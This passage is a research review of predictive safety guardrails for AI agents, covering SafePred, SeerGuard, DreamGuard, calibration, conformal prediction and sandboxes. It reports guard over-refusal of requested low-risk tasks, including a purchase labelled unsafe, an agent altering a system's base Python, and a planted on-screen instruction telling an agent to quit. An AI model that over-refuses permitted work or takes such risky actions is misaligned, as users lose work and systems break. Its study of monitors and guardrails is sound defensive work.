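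*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls such guardrails reactive and describes a case they can miss. An agent was setting up a software project that needed a different version of the programming language Python. The instructions did not mention creating a separate environment for the project, so the agent set out to change the computer's base version. The change looks like a routine upgrade that fixes the immediate problem, but it can break the operating system's package manager and other important services that rely on the base version. Repairing them can require reinstalling the whole system. A guardrail that predicts effects could block the change because it considers the later effects on those services.

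The two kinds of guardrail are not always this distinct. A capable reviewer that knows how the system uses Python could object without writing a prediction first, and Anthropic instructs its reviewer to consider an action's real-world impact as well as the wording of the command. Writing a prediction makes the model spell out later effects and gives the agent or a person something specific to check.

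### SafePred, step by step

SafePred, the guardrail that Chen and colleagues built, works as follows:

1. A language model turns written safety documents into a list of policies and merges any that overlap. The list also includes a general policy that every action must serve the user's task.
2. The world model receives these policies, the task, the agent's plan, the current screen as text, up to seven recent steps and the proposed action.
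3. It writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen. It also writes a long-term prediction of whether the action will help or obstruct the task and whether it will be hard to undo.
4. It lists the policies that the action would violate and explains why. A fixed rule converts this list into a risk score.
5. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the world model writes advice, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts.

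If $V(a)$ is the set of policies that action $a$ would violate, $\phi$ the scoring rule and $\tau$ the threshold, the agent may act only if

$$\phi(V(a)) \le \tau$$

The world model writes the long-term prediction without a rollout. The prediction, the judgment and the advice all come from one response, so a single false assumption can affect all three.

In one example, the agent's task was to indent some lines of code, but a message planted on the screen told it to stop working. When the agent was about to give up, the world model predicted that doing so would leave the screen unchanged and the task unfinished. It found two policy violations, assigned a risk score of 0.8 and advised the agent to ignore the message.

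Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. OS-Harm has 100 desktop tasks in which the agent may follow planted instructions or make a harmful mistake of its own. WASP tests planted instructions on a code-hosting site and a forum, and its percentages imply 84 tasks. The researchers compared SafePred with a general safety prompt, a prompt that contained the full list of policies, and HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail that also gives feedback:

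| Guardrail | OS-Harm: policies followed (%) | OS-Harm: tasks completed (%) | WASP: policies followed (%) | WASP: tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| General safety prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| Full policy list in the prompt | 92.0 | 17.0 | 89.3 | 61.9 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

SafePred had the best results in every column. On WASP, it raised the number of tasks without a violation from 46 to 82, only slightly more than HarmonyGuard, which raised it to 78. On OS-Harm, HarmonyGuard's improvement was half of SafePred's.

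The two safety prompts lowered task completion, but SafePred raised it, probably because it also corrects unproductive steps. For example, it treats repeating a useless click as a violation of the policy that actions must serve the task. The higher completion rates therefore come partly from task advice and do not measure how much harm SafePred prevented.

There is much less evidence on delayed harm, the main reason for building SafePred. Chen and colleagues identified 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as insecure code or loosened file permissions. The agent followed the policies in 41 of these tasks without a guardrail, in 41 with HarmonyGuard and in all 44 with SafePred. It also followed them in all 44 with the general safety prompt, but completed only one task. It completed 11 with SafePred and 10 without a guardrail. (The results table gives SafePred's completion rate on these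 tasks as 35 percent, but this repeats the figure for all 100 tasks. The remaining figures imply 25 percent.) When SafePred ran without its long-term prediction, the agent followed the policies in 41 tasks, so the direct evidence for predicting long-term effects is a difference of three tasks.

SafePred nearly doubled the tokens used per OS-Harm task, from about 133,000 to 248,000. It also tripled the average running time, as HarmonyGuard did. A smaller version based on Qwen3-8B followed the policies in 94 percent of OS-Harm tasks, but its training examples came from the same benchmark.

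### SeerGuard on phones

SeerGuard, from July 2026, first screens the user's instruction and refuses openly harmful requests. For every other task, it receives a screenshot and the proposed action at each step. It then writes a description of the likely next state, a label of "safe" or "unsafe", and a reason for the label. If the label is "unsafe", the task ends.

Yu and colleagues had little data on risky phone use, so they combined general safety examples, relabeled phone recordings and invented scenarios. They tested the system on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks from MobileSafetyBench. Their main results are weighted scores that combine two rates, and solving for those rates gives these percentages:

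| Agent | Guard | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 43 | 42 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 14 | 29 | 29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | SeerGuard | 13 | 34 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 37 | 92 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | SeerGuard | 13 | 65 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 46 | 93 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SeerGuard | 16 | 69 | 26 |

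SeerGuard cut the completion of high-risk tasks by about two-thirds for all three agents. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also each completed about a quarter fewer low-risk tasks, although Yu and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as minimal.

The untrained model prevented almost as many harmful completions as the trained one when it served as the guard. The additional training mainly reduced unnecessary refusals, from 29 to 17 percent. Yu and colleagues did not test a version that judged actions without predicting the next state, so their results do not show how much the prediction contributed.

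One of their invented training examples may help explain the refusals. The user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, and the agent proposes to click the checkout button. The example contains the correct prediction that the payment page will open, but its label for the click is "unsafe" because the click could lead to an unauthorized payment. A model trained on such examples may block purchases that the user requested.

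### DreamGuard and a second test of SafePred

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail designed to detect risks that build up over several steps. In one example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and then creates a public link to it. Each step can look routine, but together they expose the file.

DreamGuard makes its predictions as lists of numbers instead of text. A language model converts each observation and action into a list of numbers, and a small network keeps a running summary of the session. The network uses this summary to predict the next state, then calculates two scores, one for immediate danger and one for risk that is building up. Depending on the scores, DreamGuard allows the action, holds it or blocks it. A decision takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with several seconds for SafePred, but a reviewer cannot read the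 numbers to find out what DreamGuard predicts will go wrong.

Lin and colleagues tested guardrails on recorded sessions from four benchmarks. They counted a harmful session as caught if the guardrail intervened at any point, and a harmless session as a false alarm if it did the same there. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful sessions caught, then the percentage of harmless sessions with a false alarm:

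| Benchmark | DreamGuard | SafePred | AgentDoG-1.5 (reactive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96 / 4 | 37 / 44 | 56 / 59 |
| AgentDojo | 77 / 29 | 34 / 5 | 77 / 20 |
| Agent Security Bench | 74 / 14 | 38 / 1 | 25 / 2 |
| ASSE-Security | 77 / 10 | 15 / 31 | 37 / 1 |

DreamGuard performed best on SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data and thresholds. On AgentDojo, AgentDoG caught the same share of harmful sessions as DreamGuard, with fewer false alarms.

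SafePred did far worse here than in its developers' own tests, partly because the tests measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted tasks that ended without a policy violation, and on OS-Harm 87 percent of tasks did so even without a guardrail. Lin and colleagues counted how many harmful sessions SafePred flagged, and they tested it on recordings, where its advice could not change the agent's later steps. Still, the low figures suggest that SafePred's detection does not transfer easily to new kinds of tasks.

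Lin and colleagues also ran a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, on 48 harmful and 52 harmless cases. Without a guardrail, 9 of the harmful cases ended safely and the agent completed 49 of the harmless ones. With DreamGuard, the figures were 35 and 47, and with SafePred they were 20 and 35. With TS-Guard, which judges actions without predicting later states, they were 32 and 47, only three fewer safe outcomes than with DreamGuard.

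### How much of the gain comes from prediction?

Any guardrail adds a second chance to catch a problem, so an improvement over an unguarded agent does not show that predictions help. Lin and colleagues tested whether they do by having DreamGuard score the current state instead of the predicted one. On ASSE-Security, this version caught almost as many harmful sessions as the full system (76.1 percent compared with 77.2 percent), but false alarms rose from 9.8 to 25.4 percent. In this system, prediction mainly helped the guardrail avoid flagging harmless actions.

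The most detailed study of textual predictions, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026), compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent had no predictions. In the second, it could request a prediction but could also ignore it. In the third, a gate checked the prediction for each eligible action and sent unacceptable actions back for revision. The same language model usually served as both agent and world model.

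On HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office-style digital workflows, the safety score measures how well an agent stays within its permitted tools, files and flows of information. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: optional prediction | Safety: gate | Completion: no prediction | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
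| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate improved safety for all four agents, while optional predictions made two of them less safe. Agents that requested a prediction usually changed their action afterwards, but at most 20 percent of the changes the researchers assessed made the action safer.

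The gate was less reliable on simulated household tasks. Gemini's rate of confirmed safe success rose from 20 to 33 percent, but the other three agents did slightly or clearly worse. GLM's rate, for example, fell from 28 to 21 percent.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions to find out whether their content mattered. Replacing them with irrelevant text raised Qwen's safety score on HarnessAudit by another 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5. When the predictions were completely inverted, the safety score reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that accomplishes almost nothing has few opportunities to break a rule, so a high safety score alone is weak evidence that a guardrail can identify dangerous actions. The accurate predictions did let the agent finish more of its work than the altered ones.

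Replacing the predictions with real results from a sandbox gave a safety score of 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions. Better information about a single action did not prevent violations later in the task. In one recorded session, the agent took a prediction of zero risk as reassurance and went ahead without further checks.

The gate used about 6.3 times as many tokens per digital task as the unguarded agent. A fairer comparison would give the same number of tokens to a reviewer that judges the action without predicting its effects. HarmonyGuard in the SafePred experiments comes close to such a reviewer, but it also differs from SafePred in ways other than not making predictions.

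### The checkout test

Li and colleagues ran a simpler test in *From Word to World*. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task, so the agent cannot correct a wrong one. Before each purchase, their trained world model predicted whether it would complete the task successfully. The agent bought the product only if the answer was yes, and otherwise continued shopping. The researchers varied the maximum number of checks per task and measured the percentage of tasks that the agent completed:

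| Agent | No checks | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 27.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

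Every agent did better with checks than without them, but more checks did not always help. GPT-4o kept improving up to 50 checks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 61 to 65 percent with four checks and fell back to 62 percent with 50. Li and colleagues explain that each check adds to the agent's history and changes its later behavior. This makes the session less like the recordings that trained the world model, so the model's predictions become less reliable. They recommend between two and ten checks. Repeated checks also give the agent more chances to find a purchase that the model wrongly approves.

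Task success is only an indirect measure of the harm these checks prevented. Suppose an unguarded agent buys the right product in 30 of 100 tasks and the wrong one in 70. If a guardrail stops 40 of the wrong purchases but the agent never finds the right products in those tasks, the success rate stays at 30 percent. A guardrail could also raise the success rate while still allowing most of the wrong purchases. To measure prevention, the researchers would have to count wrong purchases with and without the check. To isolate the effect of the prediction, they would also need a comparison in which the agent reconsiders each purchase without one.

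### What the error rates mean when harm is rare

Safety benchmarks often contain about as many harmful cases as harmless ones. In ordinary use, most actions are harmless, so even dry runs with a low false-alarm rate can flag more harmless actions than harmful ones.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. A check that catches 90 percent of the harmful actions blocks 45 and misses 5. If it also blocks 2 percent of the other 9,950, it produces 199 false alarms. It therefore blocks 244 actions in total, and only 18 percent of them are harmful. In general, if $b$ is the share of actions that are harmful, $r$ the share of harmful actions that the check catches and $f$ the share of harmless actions that it blocks, the share of blocked actions that are harmful is

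$$\frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}$$

The check is worthwhile when $45L > 199C$, where $L$ is the loss avoided by preventing one harmful action and $C$ is the loss from one false alarm. A harmful action therefore has to be more than about 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Almost any permanent loss of data is that bad if a false alarm wastes only a few seconds, but it may not be if each false alarm stops a task that takes hours.

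None of the textual guardrails above has published results as good as 90 and 2 percent. Chen and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 4.5 percent for SafePred on individual WASP actions, but no separate catch rate. The table below applies other published rates to 10,000 cases with 50 harmful ones. A case is a single action for auto mode and a whole session for DreamGuard and SafePred:

| Check | Caught (%) | False alarms (%) | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases blocked | Share of blocks that are harmful (%) |
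|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90 | 2 | 5 | 199 | 18 |
| DreamGuard on SafetyDrift | 96.3 | 3.7 | 2 | 368 | 12 |
| DreamGuard on ASSE-Security | 77.2 | 9.8 | 11 | 975 | 4 |
| SafePred on Agent Security Bench | 37.5 | 1.2 | 31 | 119 | 14 |
| Auto mode, quick filter only | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3 | 846 | 5 |
| Auto mode, filter and full review | 83 | 0.4 | 9 | 40 | 51 |

Claude Code's auto mode has the fewest false alarms, and it judges actions without a written forecast. A quick filter examines each command, and the reviewer reasons in writing only about the commands that the filter flags. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, but it measured misses on only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far.

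False-alarm rates per action and per session are not directly comparable, because false alarms accumulate over a session. If false alarms are independent, a rate of 2 percent per action produces at least one in 45 percent of harmless 30-step tasks. That share is 75 percent at SafePred's rate of 4.5 percent and 11 percent at auto mode's 0.4 percent. The response to a block therefore matters a great deal. SeerGuard ends the task, while auto mode tells the agent to find a safer way and prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

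Sending every doubtful action to a person works poorly if most of the warnings are false. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of them refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

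Catch rates also depend heavily on the test cases. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test that used server-maintenance tasks such as deleting old branches and canceling jobs. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the harmful actions in this test, compared with 17 percent in Anthropic's sample. It also blocked 19.8 percent of the harmless actions. Some misses occurred because 93 of the 253 actions never reached the reviewer, but the reviewer still missed 70 percent of the harmful actions that did reach it.

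## How can a system tell when to trust a prediction?

A guardrail's published error rates describe its average performance, but an operator has to decide whether to trust each prediction. A trust signal is a number attached to each prediction to help with that decision. The system relies on the prediction if the number is high, and looks up more facts, asks a person or drops the action if it is low. Signals learned from real outcomes work well on familiar tasks, but every kind of signal is less reliable in unfamiliar situations, which is where signals are most needed in a dry run.

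### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among all predictions with confidence $c$, a share $c$ should be correct:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Suppose a world model makes 200 predictions. It gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 70 of these are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 60 are right. The model is calibrated at 0.6 and overconfident at 0.9. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

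$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|0.70 - 0.90| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|0.60 - 0.60| = 0.10$$

A useful confidence score must be well calibrated and also generally lower on wrong predictions than on right ones. A model that is right 95 percent of the time and always reports 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which 5 percent of its predictions are wrong. The usual measure of how well a score separates right from wrong predictions is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

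A signal can do well on both counts in familiar conditions and fail elsewhere. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) tested learned physics simulations with gravity and the bounciness of a ball set far from their training values. The AUROC of the trust signal fell below chance, meaning that wrong predictions tended to receive higher trust scores than right ones. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026), which also does not use textual models, warns that existing uncertainty estimates can stay overconfident about unfamiliar actions. It gives each predicted step a trust score and multiplies the scores along a rollout, so ten steps at 0.95 each would have a combined trust of about 0.60.

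Low confidence can come from chance in the environment or from the model's lack of knowledge, and Wang and colleagues separate the two. Looking something up, such as the off-site backup log in the disk example, helps only with a lack of knowledge.

### FOREAGENT and stated confidence

The simplest signal is the confidence a language model gives with its prediction. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, used it in FOREAGENT, an agent for machine-learning projects in which a single run can take up to nine hours. A language model reads the task, a report on the data and two complete programs, then predicts which program will score higher and gives a confidence between 0 and 1.

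Over 18,438 pairs of programs from 26 tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5 percent of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even running both programs and comparing their scores on validation data picks the winner on the final test only 72.2 percent of the time.

FOREAGENT writes ten candidate programs at a time, compares them in pairs with a confidence threshold of 0.7, and runs only the top-ranked one. On five scientific tasks, it converged six times as fast as AIDE, an agent that runs every candidate. It also explored 3.2 times as many programs and beat a 6 percent larger share of human contestants. These gains come from the whole system, so they do not show how much the confidence threshold contributed.

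Zheng and colleagues call the model's confidence well calibrated because accuracy rises with it. That makes the confidence useful for ranking predictions, but the correlation alone does not show that predictions made with 0.7 confidence are right 70 percent of the time. A mistake also does little harm in FOREAGENT. It discards a good program or wastes a run, and the real result of that run then corrects the prediction. If a dry run wrongly predicts that a delete command is safe, the real result comes only after the data is gone.

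### Reading confidence from the model's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each word fragment it writes, and a developer can use these probabilities instead of asking the model to state its confidence as a number. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang et al., 2026) provides the best evidence for this approach from a textual world model. It trained a small language model on 497,056 recorded program runs to predict what a machine-learning program would print, including error messages. The model first predicts the type of error, or no error, and the probability of that choice serves as its confidence.

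On 1,700 new programs, the predicted output matched the real one 77.9 percent of the time. When Ko and colleagues divided the predictions into five groups by confidence, accuracy rose steadily from the lowest group to the highest. Their agent then ran a program only if confidence was low or the predicted score was the best so far, and otherwise used the prediction. Across five search methods, this saved 30 to 40 percent of running time and changed the average leaderboard position by between −0.9 and +4.7 percentile points. In a separate test, choosing which runs to skip by confidence took 19 percent less running time than choosing at random, with a similar final result.

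Accuracy fell to 53.3 percent on three tasks that were not in training. The model is also least accurate at predicting timeouts, and because the agent never runs a program that the model predicts will time out, false timeout predictions are never discovered.

The larger problem for a safety check is that this confidence covers only whether and how the program will crash. The Steam script's delete command would run without an error whether it cleared Steam's folder or the user's files. A model could correctly predict, with high confidence, that the command will run without an error and still be wrong about what it deletes. A safety check would need a confidence estimate for the consequence that matters, such as whether anyone can restore the files.

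### Repeated samples and second opinions

Agreement among repeated predictions is another possible signal, but the evidence for it comes mainly from question answering. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) sampled several answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. When the answers fell into many groups, they were more likely to be wrong. Grouping by meaning matters for world models too, because two correct descriptions of the same page can share few words. WebDreamer averages its repeated simulations but does not treat a wide spread among them as a warning.

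Samples from one model tend to repeat its systematic errors, so they can agree on a wrong prediction. Disagreement among separately trained models is a better sign that a prediction may be wrong, though language models trained on similar text may share errors. Most of the evidence for using disagreement this way comes from control tasks, where Wang and colleagues note that planning with several models made learning more efficient.

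### Comparing predictions with results

Recording what happened after each prediction is the most direct way to check whether confidence is justified. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the program pairs from FOREAGENT's study to train ForeCritic, which outputs the probability that one program will beat the other. ForeCritic is not a textual world model, because it doesn't describe what either program would do.

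Before this training, the model had an average confidence of 0.89 but was right only 54.5 percent of the time. After training on 5,000 pairs with known winners, it was right on 79.4 percent of 12,438 new pairs, with a calibration error of 0.025. A higher confidence threshold left fewer but more accurate decisions:

| Minimum confidence | Pairs decided (%) | Decisions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 79.4 |
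| 0.7 | 72.2 | 86.8 |
| 0.9 | 38.3 | 95.2 |

Rescaling the untrained model's confidence also corrected its calibration, but the model was still right only 54.5 percent of the time. ForeCritic was right 71.5 percent of the time on pairs in which neither program had appeared in training.

Lee and colleagues criticize systems such as FOREAGENT for predicting outcomes at all. They prove that predicting an outcome from the task and the code cannot lead to a better decision than the best one that could be made directly from the same information. Longer reasoning does not change this limit, but new evidence, such as a trial run on a small part of the data, does. The theorem applies to ideal decision-makers, so it does not show that real models should skip the prediction. ForeCritic's advantage over prompted language models may come mostly from its training on real results. A person reviewing a deletion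 can also check a written prediction more easily than a single probability.

Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, trained a coding agent to judge its own forecasts. Before each action, the agent predicts whether a test will pass and whether the command will finish cleanly, then marks the forecast "trust" or "abstain". A program compares the forecast with the real result. During training, a correct trusted forecast earns $\alpha$, a wrong one costs $\gamma$, and abstaining costs $\kappa$. If $p$ is the probability that the forecast is right, trusting it pays better than abstaining when

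$$p > \frac{\gamma - \kappa}{\alpha + \gamma}$$

For example, with $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 9$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the agent should trust a forecast only if it is more than 85 percent likely to be right. A developer who worries more about wrong forecasts can raise the penalty.

In the largest version, the share of correct forecasts rose from 44 to 69 percent during training, and the agent increasingly abstained from forecasting the steps that remained uncertain. It solved 57.2 percent of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.0 percent for an agent trained without forecasts. When the agent abstains, it normally still carries out the action. This is acceptable in an isolated container, where the real results are easy to obtain.

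A live guardrail gets much less feedback. If it blocks an action, nobody learns whether the action would have been harmful, so the record contains results only for the actions it approved. Even those results can be hard to interpret, because a bad one may come from a wrong prediction or from a poor decision based on a correct prediction. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that passive observation cannot always distinguish these causes. It recommends targeted checks of the comparison that a decision depends on, rather than judging the world model as a whole.

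### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a guarantee. Instead of naming one outcome, it produces a set of outcomes that contains the real one with a chosen probability. The method works as follows:

1. Set aside $n$ recorded actions that played no part in training the model.
2. For each one, calculate an error score, such as $1 - \hat{P}(y \mid h, a)$, where $y$ is the outcome that really followed action $a$ after history $h$. The score is high if the model considered that outcome unlikely.
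3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. Call it $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new action, include every outcome whose score would be at most $\hat{q}$.

Suppose there are 99 recorded actions and the acceptable miss rate is 10 percent. The threshold is then the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 0.15. For a new delete command, the model gives "files go to the trash" a probability of 0.75, "files are permanently deleted" 0.20 and "command fails" 0.05. The set contains the first two outcomes, so a cautious guardrail would stop the command even though the most likely outcome is harmless.

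The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, although a poor model produces large, unhelpful sets. It requires only that the new case be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that any order of the cases would have been equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to fall at any position among the $n + 1$ scores. If there are 100 scores, it is at or below the 90th at least 90 percent of the time.

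To guarantee a miss rate of 0.1 percent, the method needs at least 999 recorded actions before it can exclude any outcome. Like average accuracy, the guarantee applies to all actions together, so the method can meet it and still fail often on the rare irreversible ones. Developers can calibrate separately on irreversible actions, but then they need enough recordings of real losses.

The agent's own choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 actions, and the sets contain the real outcome for 950 of them. The other 50 actions would destroy data, but their sets contain only harmless outcomes. Another 400 actions also have sets with only harmless outcomes, and these actions really are harmless. If the agent carries out only the 450 actions that look safe, 50 of them, or 11 percent, destroy data. Selecting the actions that look safe has raised the miss rate from 5 percent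 to 11 percent.

Each action also changes the situations the agent meets next, so later cases may look less and less like the recorded ones. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adjusts the threshold after every hit or miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near its target. But each adjustment comes after the outcome, so it would be too late to prevent damage from an irreversible action.

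The closest applications come from robotics. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to a language model that chose a robot's next action. The method produced a set of possible actions, rather than predicted consequences, and the robot asked a person for help if the set contained more than one action. Among textual systems, WAC and SafePred use fixed thresholds without conformal prediction's statistical guarantee.

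### Guardrails that learn from outcomes

Control engineers have long used safety filters, which replace a machine's planned action if it would make a later failure unavoidable. *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, introduces such a filter for language-model agents, called ReGuard. It learns from the results of many action sequences how close to failure the agent will come even if it does its best from now on, without writing out a prediction.

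Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance from failure in state $s$, with negative values for failure. The safety value of a situation $z$ is

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi} \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t)$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all the ways the agent could act from then on. If $V(z)$ is negative, failure is unavoidable. ReGuard estimates this value for each proposed action and substitutes a safer action if the estimate is too low.

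In one test, an agent has a $50 budget and a cart of seven items totaling $469.89, and it can remove only five of them before checkout. An unguarded agent first removed items costing $68.50 and $23.95, and could still have reached a total of $31.46. It then removed a $14.47 item, which raised the lowest total it could reach to $50.99 and made failure unavoidable. A check that looks only one step ahead would have missed this, because each removal lowered the cart's total.

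ReGuard stayed within budget in seven of eight such tests, as did GPT-4o without special training. In a driving simulation described in text, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs, compared with 39.5 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. It approved 99 percent of the actions from which it could still recover but identified only 56 percent of those from which it could not, so it was overconfident about its ability to recover.

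The outcomes in these experiments came from simulators, where a crash does no harm. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many settings lack a simulator with reliable safety outcomes.

### Making predicted consequences the basis of safety

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) go much further in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposing that developers prove an AI system safe before using it. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. With a set of plausible world models $\mathcal{M}$ and an acceptable risk $\delta$, the proof could establish that

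$$\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} P_M(\text{harm} \mid a) \le \delta$$

One argument for this approach is that a proof covers every situation the world model describes, while tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. Nobody has to understand the agent's inner workings or trust its motives, because a plan without a valid proof does not run. Experts can also examine the proof's assumptions separately from the agent, much as engineers check the loads a bridge design assumes.

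Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of that proposal, has also proposed separating prediction from action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. It would develop theories to explain the available data $D$ and answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's action causes harm, averaged over the theories $T$:

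$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

If this probability is too high, the guardrail blocks the action. A predictor without goals would have no motive to hide a danger so that a plan could go ahead.

Suppose the data make it 90 percent likely that a cloud provider keeps deleted backups. A deletion has a 1 percent chance of causing a permanent loss if the provider keeps them and a 95 percent chance if it does not. The average risk is 10.4 percent, which is enough to justify a check, but a prediction based only on the most likely case would put the risk at 1 percent. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider a more cautious rule that relies on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, which would give 95 percent in this example.

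The main objection is that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. A 30-step plan may be proven to have at most a 0.1 percent risk in the model, but if the model can be off by one percentage point at each step, the error bound for rollouts implies that the real risk could be about 26 percent. If every theory omits the fact that one command also deletes the backups, neither the average nor the most pessimistic estimate will include that loss.

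Proponents reply that the model only has to cover the effects that matter for safety, and that it can allow for ignorance by including many possibilities and assuming the worst of them. They say people can inspect the model, and a monitor can switch the system to a simple, safe mode when observations depart from the model's predictions. They also argue that every safety case depends on assumptions about the world, and that their approach at least makes those assumptions explicit.

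The reply is strongest where people have already written down the rules, as with company workflows that change records automatically. A program could follow those rules exactly if it had the current records. The reply is much weaker for the open web, where no existing model is nearly accurate enough. Assuming the worst there would block much ordinary work, and a monitor that detects a wrong prediction only after a permanent deletion cannot prevent the loss.

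## When is a real sandbox, a preview or an undo better?

If the real software can test an action harmlessly or reverse it completely, that is usually better than a prediction, because the result doesn't depend on what a model has learned. A textual dry run is most useful for actions that nobody can try out or take back, such as sending a message. Every method has gaps:

| Method | What it gets exactly right | What it cannot cover | Main cost |
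|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | How the real program behaves on the copied data | Anything outside the copy | Building and resetting the copy |
| Preview built into the software | The changes the software would request, given the state it reads | Effects in other systems | Small, but little software has one |
| Database transaction | Changes to the data, and their cancellation before they become final | Effects outside the database | May hold up other users |
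| Undo system for agents | Local changes that the system recorded | Messages, payments and leaked data | Storage, and a way to reverse each action |
| Textual dry run | Nothing for certain | Facts missing from the model's input | Calls to a language model |

### Running the action in a copy

A sandbox runs the actual command, so its result includes details that a model might miss. But the sandbox has to match the real system in the ways that affect the result. A test on a clean machine could have missed the Steam bug, for example, which depended on how the user started the script.

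Sandboxes have become much faster, so testing a local command in one can be quicker than predicting its result in text. An agent that explores several alternatives has to save and restore its sandbox many times. In the software engineering tests in *DeltaBox* (2026), saving and restoring took 39 to 51 percent of the total time with existing methods. DeltaBox reduced this to 1 or 2 percent by saving only the changes to files and memory. A simpler system in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) added about 1.8 seconds per operation, while SafePred's written predictions take several seconds per decision.

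Restoring the sandbox's files does not reverse changes the agent made outside the sandbox. If the agent rents a cloud server from inside the sandbox, the server keeps running until someone tells the cloud provider to shut it down. Cutting the sandbox off from the network prevents this, but then the agent can't test actions that need the network.

### Previews built into software

Terraform is a program that creates and changes cloud servers to match a written configuration. Its `plan` command reads the current state of the existing resources, compares it with the configuration and lists the necessary changes without making them (HashiCorp, *terraform plan command*). A textual world model usually has to infer that state from the agent's history.

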